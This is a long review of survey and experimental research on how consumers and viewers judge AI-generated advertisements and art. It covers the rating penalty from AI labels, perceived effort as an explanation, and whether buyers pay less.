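That survey came from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the American trade body for digital advertising, and the research firm Sonata Insights. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they questioned 505 Americans aged 16 to 43 and 104 executives at companies that spend at least $1 million a year on media. MarketingProfs' *AI Ads* reports that 82% of the executives believed Gen Z and millennial consumers felt positive about AI-generated ads, but only 45% of those consumers did.

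The gap between executives' beliefs about consumers and consumers' actual views was 37 points, up from 32 in a similar 2024 survey. Debra Aho Williamson, founder of Sonata Insights, says in Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026) that she had expected young people to warm to the advertisements with more exposure, "but in fact, the gap widened". However, the gap could have widened because executives became more optimistic, without consumers' views getting worse. According to PPC Land's *IAB introduces disclosure framework as Gen Z trust in AI ads plummets*, 20% of consumers described brands that use AI as "manipulative", and executives were significantly less likely to do so.

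The IAB, as a trade body, has little obvious reason to exaggerate its own members' misjudgment, although it did release disclosure guidelines alongside the findings. The small sample is a bigger worry. The survey found negative feelings among 39% of Gen Z consumers and 20% of millennials, but the method note in eMarketer's *Opinions on AI-Generated Ads Among US Gen Z and Millennials, Jan 2026* (2026) lists only 150 people from each generation. At that size, each percentage could be off by 6 to 8 points by chance. Millennials are probably less negative than Gen Z, but the exact difference is uncertain.

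The IAB's 39% is also far below the 66% that Gallup found among adults under 30 a few months later. The two surveys used different samples and questions and slightly different age ranges, any of which might explain the gap.

### How the wording moves the answer

In Britain, for example, several pollsters have asked about AI and trust in slightly different ways. Three of the figures come from Retail Times' *Shoppers turn against AI adverts as small firms count the cost*, published on 26 November 2026.

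| What the question was about | Negative answer | Source and sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| A product image made by AI | About 20% would not trust it | Censuswide for Sherwen Studios, in Retail Times |
| Visible AI marketing | 31% trust the brand less | Poll for Photoroom, in Retail Times |
| Knowing that AI generated a brand's content | 42% trust the brand less | YouGov, with Meltwater |
| Wider use of AI to create advertising images or video | 44% trust the companies less | Ipsos, its own survey |
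| Marketplace images that look generated or heavily edited | 55% trust the marketplace less | Poll for Photoroom, in Retail Times |
| AI-generated actors in advertisements | 78% trust the brand less | YouGov, its own survey |

The questions measure different things. "Look generated or heavily edited" describes a visible fault, and some of the 55% may be objecting to retouching by humans. "AI-generated actors" suggests a fake person, whereas "content" could be a line of text. The answer options matter too. Meltwater's respondents could say that AI made no difference to their trust or that it depended on how the brand used it, which gave undecided people alternatives to "less". Within the Ipsos survey, a gentler verb changed the balance of answers. Across the 30 countries, 34% said they would trust companies more for using AI for "enhancing product images" and 27% said less. For "creating"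 advertising images or video, 30% said more and 31% said less.

Retail Times opens its story with a warning that small businesses risk driving customers away by using AI images. The warning is based on a survey of 2,000 adults, in which one in five shoppers said they would not trust an AI-made product image, but did not say they would stop buying from the shop. The story also quotes the owner of an app for booking photographers, who stands to gain if businesses abandon AI pictures, and Photoroom sells photo-editing software.

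Many participants in the Ipsos and Syracuse test gave opinions on AI-made advertisements as a category, though they couldn't reliably recognise them. Only 25% of the people who watched an AI-made advertisement were even somewhat confident that AI had made it. When Ipsos asked the 3,000 American participants to compare advertisements made with and without AI, 46% said those made without it were more emotionally engaging, and 18% chose those made with it.

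### Why a threatened boycott is weak evidence

Most of these questions are about trust, and a shopper can trust a company less while continuing to buy from it. A promise to avoid a brand would be stronger evidence, but still not very strong. To keep it, the shopper has to notice the AI, connect it with the brand, remember the objection at the till and accept whatever the alternative costs. Survey respondents don't have to notice the AI, because the question mentions it. Being asked also suggests to them that AI is something a person might reasonably object to, and "I'd shop elsewhere" is an easy way to express disapproval.

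As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of a shop's customers say they would leave over AI pictures. If a quarter of them notice the pictures, and half of those who notice leave, the shop loses 2.5% of its customers (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5). The owner would struggle to detect a loss that small, even if the survey answers were sincere.

Public calls for a boycott, like survey answers, can overstate how much buyers will penalise AI-generated images. Retail Times reports that stallholders at Manchester's Christmas markets had to defend their AI-made posters in 2026 after customers called for a boycott online. Posting a complaint takes less commitment than giving up a favourite stall, and some people who post may never have planned to visit. Surveys can also understate the penalty, because a shopper who scrolls past a dull AI-made advertisement hasn't decided to avoid the seller and won't report a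 boycott.

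## How an AI label changes judgments of the same picture

Almost half of the Americans in Pew's survey predicted that an AI label wouldn't change how they judged a picture. In experiments that test this kind of prediction on real pictures, people on average rate the same picture lower when it carries an AI label. The gap tends to be small for liking and beauty, and larger for skill, meaning and worth. The Pew respondents could still be right about themselves, because the average can fall even if half of the viewers don't react.

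### How the experiments work

In their first study, published in July 2023, Bellaiche and colleagues assigned labels to their 30 pictures separately for each participant, so the same picture could be labelled as human work for one person and AI work for another. Half of the pictures were abstract and half showed recognisable things. Participants rated the pictures on scales from 1 to 5 and reported what each label said. The researchers discarded the 113 of 4,470 responses in which participants misreported the label, then compared each person's average ratings under the two labels.

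The label made little difference to how much the 149 participants liked the pictures (an effect size of 0.17) or how beautiful they found them (0.22). It made more difference to how profound the pictures seemed (0.47) and how much money people thought they were worth (0.61). In a second study of 148 people, which replicated the main results, the label changed liking by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

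A team at Columbia University ran its first two experiments on similar questions in 2017 and 2018, before the public had image generators. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures on eight seven-point scales. Half of the pictures were lesser-known paintings by established artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and half were AI imitations of their styles. Ratings averaged 0.18 points lower under the AI label, with the widest gaps for how expensive (0.45) and how skilful (0.30) the work looked. More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without labels.

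In 2017 nobody had complained about AI-made Christmas advertisements or called AI images slop, so those controversies can't have created the label effect, though they may have strengthened it since. A 2023 study by Millet and colleagues also found lower ratings for AI-labelled art.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, repeated the test with a much newer generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and took unusual care to exclude visible faults. They first showed pairs of paintings, one AI-made and one human-made, to more than 240 people and told them their pay would depend on picking out the AI-made one. They kept only the AI-made pictures that people couldn't reliably identify. In the main experiment, 65 other participants rated these pictures 4.87 out of 7 on average with an AI label and 5.29 with a human label.

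Mangled hands or glossy surfaces can't explain that gap, which counts against the faults view. The gap fits the human-making view and is also compatible with the mostly-talk view.

### What the pooled research found

De Rooij's meta-analysis, published in November 2025, combined the results of experiments from January 2017 to September 2024 that compared AI-labelled art with art labelled as human-made or not labelled at all. De Rooij used a model of how people experience art to sort the measurements into three groups.

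| Kind of judgment | Examples | Studies | Effects measured | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Colour, shape, vividness | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Emotion and value | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | 94 | Small |
| Knowledge and meaning | Creativity, profundity, skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

The pattern resembles the one in Bellaiche's first study. After seeing an AI label, a viewer can find a picture about as pretty as before but think it has less depth.

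The perception result is the most surprising and rests on the fewest studies. The label may make colours look duller, or people who dislike a picture may give it lower ratings on every scale. The Columbia experiments give another reason for caution. When the team compared people who saw only AI-labelled pictures with people who saw only unlabelled ones, the gaps in ratings such as colourfulness and complexity were no longer statistically significant, though the gaps in skill and expensiveness remained.

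The size of the penalty also depended on participants' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting. According to Dolan, older participants showed more bias than younger ones, and the bias was larger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. Researchers often test students in laboratories and recruit older adults online, so some of the apparent effect of age could be an effect of setting, or the reverse.

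Individual experiments provide little support for the age pattern. Bellaiche and colleagues found no link between age and bias in their first study, and some of the clearest recent effects come from students. In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested 60 people recruited on a Chinese campus, whose average age was 21. The participants rated AI-labelled pictures lower for creativity, aesthetic value, delicacy and liking, with effect sizes from 0.63 to 0.92.

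Unlike most researchers, Zhang and colleagues gave each picture the same label for every participant, so the pictures labelled as AI could have been weaker by chance. To check, they had 62 other people rate the pictures without labels. The two sets scored almost the same for liking, at 5.45 and 5.50 out of 9, so the label remains the best explanation for the difference in the original ratings.

Findings conflict on whether the bias against AI-labelled pictures depends on their style. In de Rooij's analysis, recognisable subjects reduced the bias in judgments of meaning but increased it in emotional responses. Bellaiche's first study found a wider gap for recognisable subjects in both liking and profundity, but the second did not. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps for abstract and figurative work.

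Attitudes to AI have a more consistent influence, though not in every case. People who felt more positive about AI showed less bias on all four of Zhang's measures. In Bellaiche's second study, positive attitudes changed the label's effect on ratings of profundity and worth, but not of liking or beauty. The Columbia team surveyed a representative sample of 709 Americans, and its results were essentially the same after accounting for attitudes to AI. Dislike of AI can increase the penalty, but it probably isn't the whole cause.

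Much of the variation between experiments in de Rooij's analysis remained unexplained. Results also vary widely in a larger meta-analysis. Its published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, covers 440 effects from 72 articles that appeared between 2002 and 2023. Most concern AI in other fields, such as management, finance and healthcare. The average effect is −0.21, where the minus sign means a worse response to AI. The prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of new studies, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. A new study could therefore plausibly find a severe penalty, no penalty or a clear preference for AI.

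An average of published experiments will also be too high if researchers or journals tend to leave out those that find no effect. Some null results do get published, and Bellaiche and colleagues cite three earlier papers that found little or no difference between the labels. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, also makes it harder to hunt for a favourable result afterwards. Several preregistered experiments found a penalty, including three by the Columbia team and three by Zhang's team on paintings. The effect therefore looks real, but its average size is less certain.

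### Does side-by-side comparison create the gap?

A participant who sees "AI" under one picture and "human" under the next can easily guess the experiment's purpose, since the labels may be the only obvious difference and the researcher asks for a separate score for each picture. Perhaps the penalty would disappear if people saw one picture at a time.

Comparing AI and human work seems to widen the gap in how people judge them. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect was −0.38 when the same people judged both and −0.19 when separate groups did. Those figures come from different studies on different subjects, so the design may not account for all of the difference. Another group of researchers compared the two designs directly, using art. They found bias mainly when AI and human work appeared together, and it arose because people rated the human work higher rather than the AI work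 lower.

But the penalty can also appear when people see only one picture. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed 316 Americans one of three Midjourney images that digital artists had posted online: a portrait, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds. Viewers who believed that AI had made the picture gave it an average of 4.32 out of 7 for beauty and emotional impact, while those who believed that a person had made it gave it 4.93.

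That is a substantial gap for people who had nothing to compare the picture with, but part of it may come from how the researchers introduced the supposed artist. The human group read that Mika J. Baker was born in 1956 and had studied at Dartmouth College, while the AI group read a short explanation of generative AI. Malecki and colleagues kept the biography brief to limit its influence, but a name, an age and an Ivy League education still give viewers more information than the word "human" would. The comparison therefore applies better to galleries, which normally name their artists, than to stock-image sites.

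Two experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty doesn't require seeing the pictures side by side either. When participants saw two pictures together with opposite labels, the gap in liking was 0.42 points. In a second experiment, participants saw the pictures one at a time and had several seconds to think, and the gap was 0.45 points. But they still saw both labels during the session, so they could compare from memory. Comparison probably enlarges the penalty but isn't always what causes it.

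### How AI art can flatter the human work beside it

The Columbia team's third experiment separated the two ways a comparison can widen the gap. Participants looked at two paintings in turn, supposedly for sale at a private gallery. Some saw human labels on both, while others saw an AI label on the first and a human label on the second. Both groups therefore saw the same second painting with the same kind of label, and only what came before it differed.

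People rated a painting higher when it followed an AI-labelled one. A preregistered experiment with 789 people found the same effect on a combined score of creativity, novelty, likeability and suitability for a gallery. An experiment with a representative American sample repeated the result with a wider range of pictures. The boost seems to come from the contrast with the AI-labelled picture.

This is better news for human artists than the usual predictions. If shoppers know which works are AI-made, human illustrators on the same page may seem more creative than they would if shown only with other human illustrators.

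The labels in these experiments were unusually stark. The AI-labelled paintings were described as the work of a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". A milder label might produce a smaller boost.

### What the label says about the machine

If de Rooij is right that presenting AI as an independent artist provokes extra hostility, the penalty should be smaller when the AI has a more limited role, and the wider research suggests that it is. In *Descriptive Statistics*, the average effect was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The word used for the machine may also matter. The average effect was −0.83 for "robots" and about −0.2 for "algorithms", "assistants" and "systems", but only 13 of the 440 effects involved robots. These comparisons are not specific to pictures,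 and the studies behind them also differ in other ways.

The best evidence on shared credit for pictures comes from the Columbia team's experiment, which found that people rate joint work between all-human and all-AI work. In it, 527 Americans judged a painting credited to an artist called Avery Taylor working with an AI program. They attributed 54% of the labour to Taylor if they had first seen an AI-labelled painting, but only 37% if they had first seen a human-labelled one. An artist who uses AI would therefore get more credit by exhibiting beside fully automated pictures than beside human-made paintings.

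The stated purpose of the AI also changes people's choices. Zhang and colleagues asked 120 people to choose one picture from each of 40 pairs, with one picture labelled as the work of a company's employees and the other as AI-made. Half read that the company wanted the AI to lighten its artists' workload, and half read that the AI might replace some of them. The second group chose the AI-labelled pictures much less often. Both groups preferred the pictures labelled as employees' work overall, so the threat to jobs increased the bias but was not its only source.

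In another of their experiments, a fictional system called SuperPainter, which supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture, scored higher than "ordinary AI" for creativity, aesthetics and delicacy, but people didn't like its pictures any better. The description was meant to suggest greater effort, but it also mentioned a 500-million-yuan investment and four years of development, which may have made the system sound more capable.

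These results show that people respond differently to the same file depending on whether it is described as "made by AI", "made by an artist using AI" or "made by the software that may replace our artists". A seller can somewhat reduce the penalty by accurately describing the human contribution, but the evidence doesn't suggest that shared credit removes it, since the Columbia participants still preferred the wholly human painting.

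### A glance or a long look

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the penalty needs time to develop. In their second experiment, 126 students first had to click a button matching the label, to ensure they noticed it. One group then saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The other group looked at each painting for at least five seconds, with no number to remember. The penalty was 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 in the unhurried one.

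If this holds outside the laboratory, someone scrolling past a labelled picture may hardly react to the label, while someone choosing a print for the bedroom may react about four times as strongly. But the researchers also told the hurried group to trust its first impression and the unhurried group to consider the picture's "intended creative meaning". The second instruction invites people to think about whether anyone intended a meaning, so it may explain some of the unhurried group's larger gap.

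The third experiment tried to help viewers find meaning in the pictures. Some of the 127 participants read a description of about 30 words beside each painting, which explained what the painting showed and what mood it might suggest. The descriptions never mentioned a creator and were identical under both labels. They significantly narrowed the gap in liking between the labels. This is encouraging for anyone who has to label AI-made work, because a caption is easy to add and doesn't require hiding anything.

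Participants in a study by Zhang and colleagues reported paying more attention to the emotion in pictures labelled as human-made. People may see less in an AI-labelled picture partly because they look for less. The evidence is only suggestive, because telling some participants to focus on emotion and others on technique didn't change what they attended to. That leaves a correlation, which can't show whether attention to emotion raises ratings or people pay more attention to pictures they like.

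### What the effect sizes mean in rating points

In the experiment by Malecki and colleagues, the human-label group gave an average rating of 4.93 on a seven-point scale, 0.61 points higher than the AI-label group's 4.32. The effect size was 0.47, which is that difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (about 1.3 points, averaged across the two groups). If ratings followed a bell curve, a random viewer from the human-label group would give a higher score than a random viewer from the AI-label group about 63 times in 100.

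The "small" and "moderate" effects in de Rooij's results can reasonably be read as about a quarter of a point and about two-thirds of a point, but only on a seven-point scale where ratings vary about as much as they did among Malecki's participants. These figures use the conventional effect sizes of 0.2 for small and 0.5 for moderate.

Comparing effect sizes across experiments can also be misleading, as the table shows. All its ratings are on seven-point scales.

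| Experiment | How people saw the labels | Gap in points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia team, first experiment | Both labels, 28 pictures | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Malecki and colleagues | One label, one picture | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues, first experiment | Both labels, in side-by-side pairs | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Wang and colleagues, unhurried viewing | Both labels, one picture at a time | 0.45 | 0.41 |
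| Wang and colleagues, hurried viewing | Both labels, one picture at a time | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The Columbia experiment has the largest effect size in the table but nearly the smallest gap. The Columbia team divided the gap by how much it varied from person to person, which was little because each person's figure was an average of many ratings. Malecki's team divided by how much people's ratings varied, which was a lot. The Columbia effect size shows that the penalty was consistent across people, while Malecki's shows that it was large compared with ordinary differences of opinion. The effect sizes from Zhang's student experiment fall from 0.63–0.92 to 0.44–0.65 when calculated the Columbia team's way.

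How much people like a picture can easily depend more on what it shows than on who they think made it. In Wang's first experiment, figurative paintings scored 0.84 points higher than abstract ones, twice the effect of the label. In Bellaiche's second study, the difference in liking between recognisable and abstract pictures was about three times the label's effect. Pictures with an AI label still scored above the midpoint of the scale in Malecki's and Wang's experiments, and 87% of the Columbia participants who saw only AI-labelled pictures considered the vast majority of them art.

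## Whether perceived low effort explains the lower ratings

The label experiments establish that people rate a picture lower when they think a machine made it, but not why. One popular explanation is that AI-made pictures seem too easy. *Dream machine* contrasts the 100 hours that a photorealistic image once took with the 10 seconds it takes now, and argues that AI has cut the link between quality and effort. As an argument about ratings, this has two premises and a conclusion:

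1. Viewers believe that an AI-made picture took little effort.
2. Viewers take effort as a sign of quality or worth, which is the effort heuristic.
3. So viewers rate the picture lower because they think it took little effort.

The conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Both premises could be true while something else about the AI label does most of the damage.

### Do people think AI-made pictures take less effort?

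People think a painting took much less time to make when it is labelled as AI art. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar of Columbia asked participants to guess how many hours a painting had taken. The average guess was 36 hours with a human label and 18 hours when the same painting had an AI label. Image generators take far less than 18 hours, so perhaps some participants imagined a machine putting paint on canvas. In the team's last experiment, the AI label reduced the estimated time by 77%.

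Participants in Bellaiche and colleagues' second study also thought that pictures labelled as AI-made had taken less effort and time. They rated the effort from 1 to 5 and estimated the time in days, hours and minutes. Magni (2021), in *The Bias in Creativity Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that people also think other creative products take less effort when AI makes them.

In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), some participants used a generator to make pictures for an exhibition of AI art, which took them about six minutes on average. They rated the effort their own pictures had needed roughly 0.8 points higher than people who had made none did. The difference could reflect their knowledge of the work involved or pride in their pictures.

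People may give little credit for writing a prompt. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) told participants about two people who had made something together, one supplying the idea and the other the labour, and asked who deserved ownership and payment. Across seven studies with 1,463 people, participants valued the labourer's contribution more, even when they had supplied the idea themselves, and perceived effort was a central reason. Someone who prompts an image generator likewise supplies the idea, while a machine does the labour.

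### Do people treat effort as a sign of quality?

The effort heuristic takes its name from *The effort heuristic* (Kruger and colleagues, 2004), which reports three experiments. Each experiment kept the work the same and changed only the number of hours it was said to have taken.

| Work | Stated hours | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| A poem | 4 or 18 | Rated it better, and worth more to a magazine, at 18 hours |
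| Two abstract paintings by Deborah Kleven | 4 for one and 26 for the other, or the reverse | Tended to prefer whichever had supposedly taken longer, and to think it worth more |
| A piece of medieval armour | 15 or 110 | Rated it higher at 110 hours, especially when the image was blurred |

Self-described art experts relied on the hours spent on a work as much as novices did. The result with blurred images of armour suggests that people rely on effort most when they can't easily judge quality. If so, effort should matter more for an abstract canvas than for a stock photograph of a stapler, because a buyer can see at once whether the photograph is suitable.

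Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks. They confirmed the result for paintings but not for the poem. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it again on Prolific, with mixed results.

The design may explain why the effect of effort was clearer for the paintings than for the poem. Each participant in the painting experiment saw two works, one said to have taken 4 hours and the other 26. Readers of the poem saw only one figure, and few people know whether 18 hours is a long time to spend on a poem. As with the AI label itself, the effect seems easier to find when people can compare works.

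People can also quickly stop using the effort heuristic. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, reminded some participants that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from long hours. Whether people judged the artist's talent before or after the quality of the work had a similar influence. In research on AI-made pictures, Bellaiche and colleagues asked participants about effort and time for each of 30 pictures. These repeated questions could have kept effort in participants' minds and made it look more important than it normally is.

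Magni's results also fit the talent idea. Among people who believed more strongly that creativity is a fixed trait, the bias against AI lowered creativity ratings less, particularly for artistic work.

Some writers support the second premise with evidence about a different phenomenon. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024), a legal paper, suggests that the belief that AI art is easy to make may have biased the US Copyright Office against it. Its evidence includes a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills, who found that students valued a discussion group more after an embarrassing initiation. Those students were justifying their own effort, which someone looking at a picture has no need to do, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about how people value someone else's work.

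### Moderators, mediators and causes

The effort argument requires perceived effort to be a mediator, meaning a step between cause and effect. The AI label would have to lower perceived effort, and lower perceived effort would have to lower the rating. A moderator, by contrast, changes the strength of an effect. Perceived effort would be a moderator if an AI label hardly mattered for quick sketches but mattered a lot for elaborate paintings.

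Bellaiche and colleagues' main result about effort concerns whether the label changed how strongly perceived effort was related to a picture's overall ratings. They estimated this relationship for several impressions of the picture, holding the others constant. The table shows how many points each rating changed, on a five-point scale, for every extra point of emotion, meaning, story or effort. Where the label made no significant difference to the relationship, both rows show the same figure.

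| Impression of the picture | Liking | Beauty | Profundity | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evokes emotion | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Personally meaningful | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Suggests a story (AI label) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Suggests a story (human label) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Took effort (AI label) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Took effort (human label) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

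Each extra point of perceived effort went with about twice as much extra liking under a human label as under an AI label. The researchers suggest that people may apply the effort heuristic only to human work. That seems too strong, since effort still went with higher liking under the AI label, and the label made no significant difference to how effort related to profundity or worth. The worth ratings are the best evidence for the effort argument, because effort was the strongest of the four predictors of worth, while emotion was the strongest predictor of liking. People may care more about effort when they price a picture than when they decide whether they like it.

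In the same analysis, a human label raised profundity ratings by 0.37 points before the researchers took these impressions into account. After they adjusted for emotion, story, meaning, effort and time, the human label lowered ratings by 0.14 points. This change suggests that the impressions could explain the entire penalty, but it does not prove mediation.

But if the AI label lowers effort scores, an AI-labelled picture that still gets 4 out of 5 for effort is probably more impressive than a human-labelled one with the same score. Matching pictures by perceived effort therefore biases the comparison towards the AI-labelled ones, which could produce the reversal on its own. The adjustment also combines five impressions, so it can't show how much perceived effort alone contributes.

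A correlation between perceived effort and ratings has at least three possible explanations. Low perceived effort may reduce liking, people who love a picture may assume it took a long time to make, or a low opinion of AI may lower every score a person gives. Statistical mediation can't show which is correct. Reich (2025), writing about AI-generated creative content, acknowledges that the main evidence for the proposed process rests on statistical mediation and that the method has valid critics. A better test would randomly vary how many hours participants are told a picture took, as Kruger and colleagues did for human work.

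Perceived effort doesn't seem to fully explain the ratings. In the Columbia team's representative American sample, people rated human-labelled work as more creative when it followed an AI-labelled picture (5.14 against 4.95), but their estimates of how long it took to make barely changed (30.9 hours against 30.5). Perceived effort therefore can't explain that rise, though it could still explain the fall in ratings for AI work.

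McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* compared creators who had worked with AI to creators who had worked with another person. People thought those who had worked with AI had put in less effort and judged them more harshly, but did not reliably rate their work lower. So an illustrator could lose standing for using AI even if clients still like the pictures.

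Perceived low effort probably explains part of why people rate images lower when they are labelled as AI-generated, and it probably explains more of the drop in price judgments than of the drop in liking. Nobody has yet shown that it explains most of either drop.

### Rival explanations

#### The belief that creativity is human

Some people may rate AI-made pictures lower because they think a machine can't create, however much work went into the result. Millet and colleagues (2023) call this an anthropocentric belief about creativity, which they define as "a uniquely human characteristic that constitutes the essence of being human" (quoted in Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026, *Made in the Image of the Creator?*). People who hold this belief show more bias against AI-labelled art. Perceived low effort would explain this only if they also think AI works less hard.

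People may rate AI-generated work lower partly because it threatens their sense of being special. *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* describes an experiment in which an AI label lowered creativity ratings only for highly useful products, and most among people who felt threatened by generative AI. Perceived low effort doesn't easily explain why the label didn't also lower ratings of less useful products. But people who firmly believe in human creativity may differ from others in many ways, and researchers can't randomly assign such beliefs as easily as labels.

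#### Contact with a person

Viewers may also want a picture to connect them with somebody's experience. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the same pictures evoked more emotion, suggested more of a story and felt more personally meaningful when they were labelled as human-made. *Dream machine* reports that, in eye-tracking studies, people spent longer looking at paintings they believed a person had made.

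Carson and colleagues describe earlier work by Fuchs and colleagues (2015), which found that buyers were more attracted to handmade goods than machine-made ones, partly because they felt that handmade goods contained the maker's love. This held after the researchers accounted for effort, quality, uniqueness and expense.

Carson and colleagues then studied makers, asking 250 British adults to think of one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. People reported feeling more authentic, or true to themselves, when they worked alone, by 1.24 points on a seven-point scale. In a mediation analysis of five possible explanations, differences in love accounted for 0.51 of those points and differences in effort for 0.16. Because the study covers how makers feel about their own work, it can't show what viewers want from a stranger's. Like all statistical mediation, the analysis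 also can't establish by itself that love caused the difference.

Research on audiences suggests something similar, though much of it concerns text. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that researchers measured effort, emotional depth and several other possible reasons for lower ratings, and that perceived authenticity explained the drop best.

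Effort and contact are hard to separate even in principle, because the time an artist spends on a painting involves both. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the research, notes that people value a work more the longer the artist spent in direct contact with it. Either effort or contact could explain that finding.

#### Consent and pay

A third possibility is that people object to companies training the generators on artists' work without permission or payment. Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, tested how much this matters to buyers. They showed 168 people pairs of AI-made pictures as wall art and asked which, if either, they would buy. The choices were hypothetical, and the pictures varied in price, material and how artists were paid for the AI's use of their style.

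People preferred pictures that earned the artist a percentage of each sale over pictures that earned the artist nothing. They also preferred pictures made without any named artist's style. A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style had no clear effect. In a separate question, 87% agreed that an artist should receive fair compensation if AI uses their style.

This is good evidence that payment affects how people choose among AI-made pictures. It can't show that worries about payment cause the gap between AI-made and human-made pictures, because every picture in the study was AI-made. The researchers also explained the payment schemes in detail beforehand, whereas an ordinary shopper may never think about them. The label effect is older than the public image generators, so worries about payment can't have caused it originally. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that copyright, appropriation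 and job losses don't capture the full range of reactions, which run from fascination to steady resistance.

### Four cells that could settle it

In an ordinary label experiment, calling a picture AI-made instead of human-made implies both a different maker and fewer hours of work. To separate the two effects, researchers would show everyone the same picture but vary the stated maker and hours independently. One group would read that a person made it in 40 hours, another that a person made it in 2 hours, and two more groups would read the same times for an AI system.

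| Explanation | Person, 40 hours | Person, 2 hours | AI, 40 hours | AI, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | High | Low | High | Low |
| Belief that only people create | High | High | Low | Low |
| Wish for contact with a person | Highest | High | Low | Low |
| Concern for artists' consent and pay | High | High | Low | Low |

If perceived effort explains the lower ratings, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a machine made the image, and an image that took a machine a long time should be rated above one that a person painted quickly. If people instead value contact with another person's experience, extra hours should raise ratings only for human work, because 40 hours of computing involve no one's experience.

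Perceived effort and the maker's identity could easily both affect ratings, and the design can measure each effect. Suppose pictures labelled human-made averaged 5.0 out of 7 with long hours and 4.6 with short hours, while those labelled AI-made averaged 4.7 and 4.3. Longer hours would then add 0.4 points whoever made the picture, and a human maker would add 0.3 points whatever the hours. An ordinary label experiment would compare only the human-made pictures with long hours and the AI-made pictures with short hours, so there would be no way to tell how much of the 0.7-point gap came from each effect.

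The table's rows for belief in human creativity and concern for artists are identical, so a study with four cells can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could measure the belief weeks beforehand and see whether it predicts who rates the AI-made picture lower. To test concern for artists, they could tell half of the participants in the AI groups that the artists whose work was in the training data had consented and received royalties. If that closed the ratings gap, payment would be the likely reason.

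The third cell is the hardest to make convincing, because participants may not believe that an AI system needed 40 hours, or may think the system was a bad one. If the label instead reads "an artist spent 40 hours directing the AI", the hours are the artist's, and the effort and contact explanations both predict a higher rating. A careful experiment would vary the machine's time and the artist's time separately.

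Existing studies test only some combinations of maker and effort. Kruger and colleagues varied the hours of work attributed to human makers. Zhang varied them for a fictional machine called SuperPainter, but the machine's description also changed in other ways, and the mixed results only partly fit the effort explanation.

### Would showing the work help?

If low perceived effort is part of the problem, sellers might reduce the penalty by showing how they made a picture. The most encouraging evidence is a 2018 study by Chamberlain and colleagues, described by Bellaiche and colleagues, in which people were less biased against computer-made art after watching robots physically produce it. It is unclear whether effort was the reason, because a robot arm with a brush also has a body and something like a manner of moving, and an image generator has neither.

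In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 70 people in Bangladesh, most of them students, what makes effort visible to them. Videos of the work in progress received 23.1% of selections, ahead of time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%). Mistakes and changes ranked lower, so adding artificial flaws to a picture is probably not a worthwhile way to show effort.

The study is much weaker on whether such evidence changes what people think a picture is worth. Its headline figure is that 72.9% would pay more for human-made work, but people were asked to compare a human work "with visible effort" and an AI work "with no process", so both the maker and the effort differed. Sultana and colleagues also write that signs of effort improved opinions of AI-made work, but they give no figures for this, and their questionnaire never asked people to rate an AI-made work with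 and without such signs.

Showing how an image was made can only help if making it took noticeable effort. For a typical small online advertisement, an accurate video would last a few seconds and confirm the viewer's suspicion that little work was involved. Showing the process is more likely to help an artist who spends a week choosing, combining and repainting generated images. The Columbia team's participants thought a painting by an artist working with AI had taken 10.6 hours longer than a wholly AI-made one and 16.5 hours less than a wholly human one. This is consistent with its middling ratings.

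Burgmer's findings suggest that people give more credit for labour than for ideas, so footage of the repainting would probably do more good than publishing a clever prompt. A description of the picture itself may be easier to provide than either. In Bellaiche's study, seeing a story in a picture was associated with a bigger rise in liking under the AI label than under the human one, and the short captions that Wang, Cao and colleagues tested narrowed the gap without mentioning effort.

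## Whether buyers pay less for machine-made pictures

People say a picture is worth much less if they think a machine made it, but experiments in which they spend real money have mostly found no detectable difference. Much of that real-money evidence concerns stories and games, and the experiments could easily have missed a modest discount.

### Imaginary prices

Columbia Business School reports that people in Horton, White and Iyengar's experiments valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower than art labelled as human-made. Their paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, reports that the label had an especially strong effect on monetary value. When they used seven-point scales, the AI label lowered ratings by less than half a point, even ratings of how expensive a work looked.

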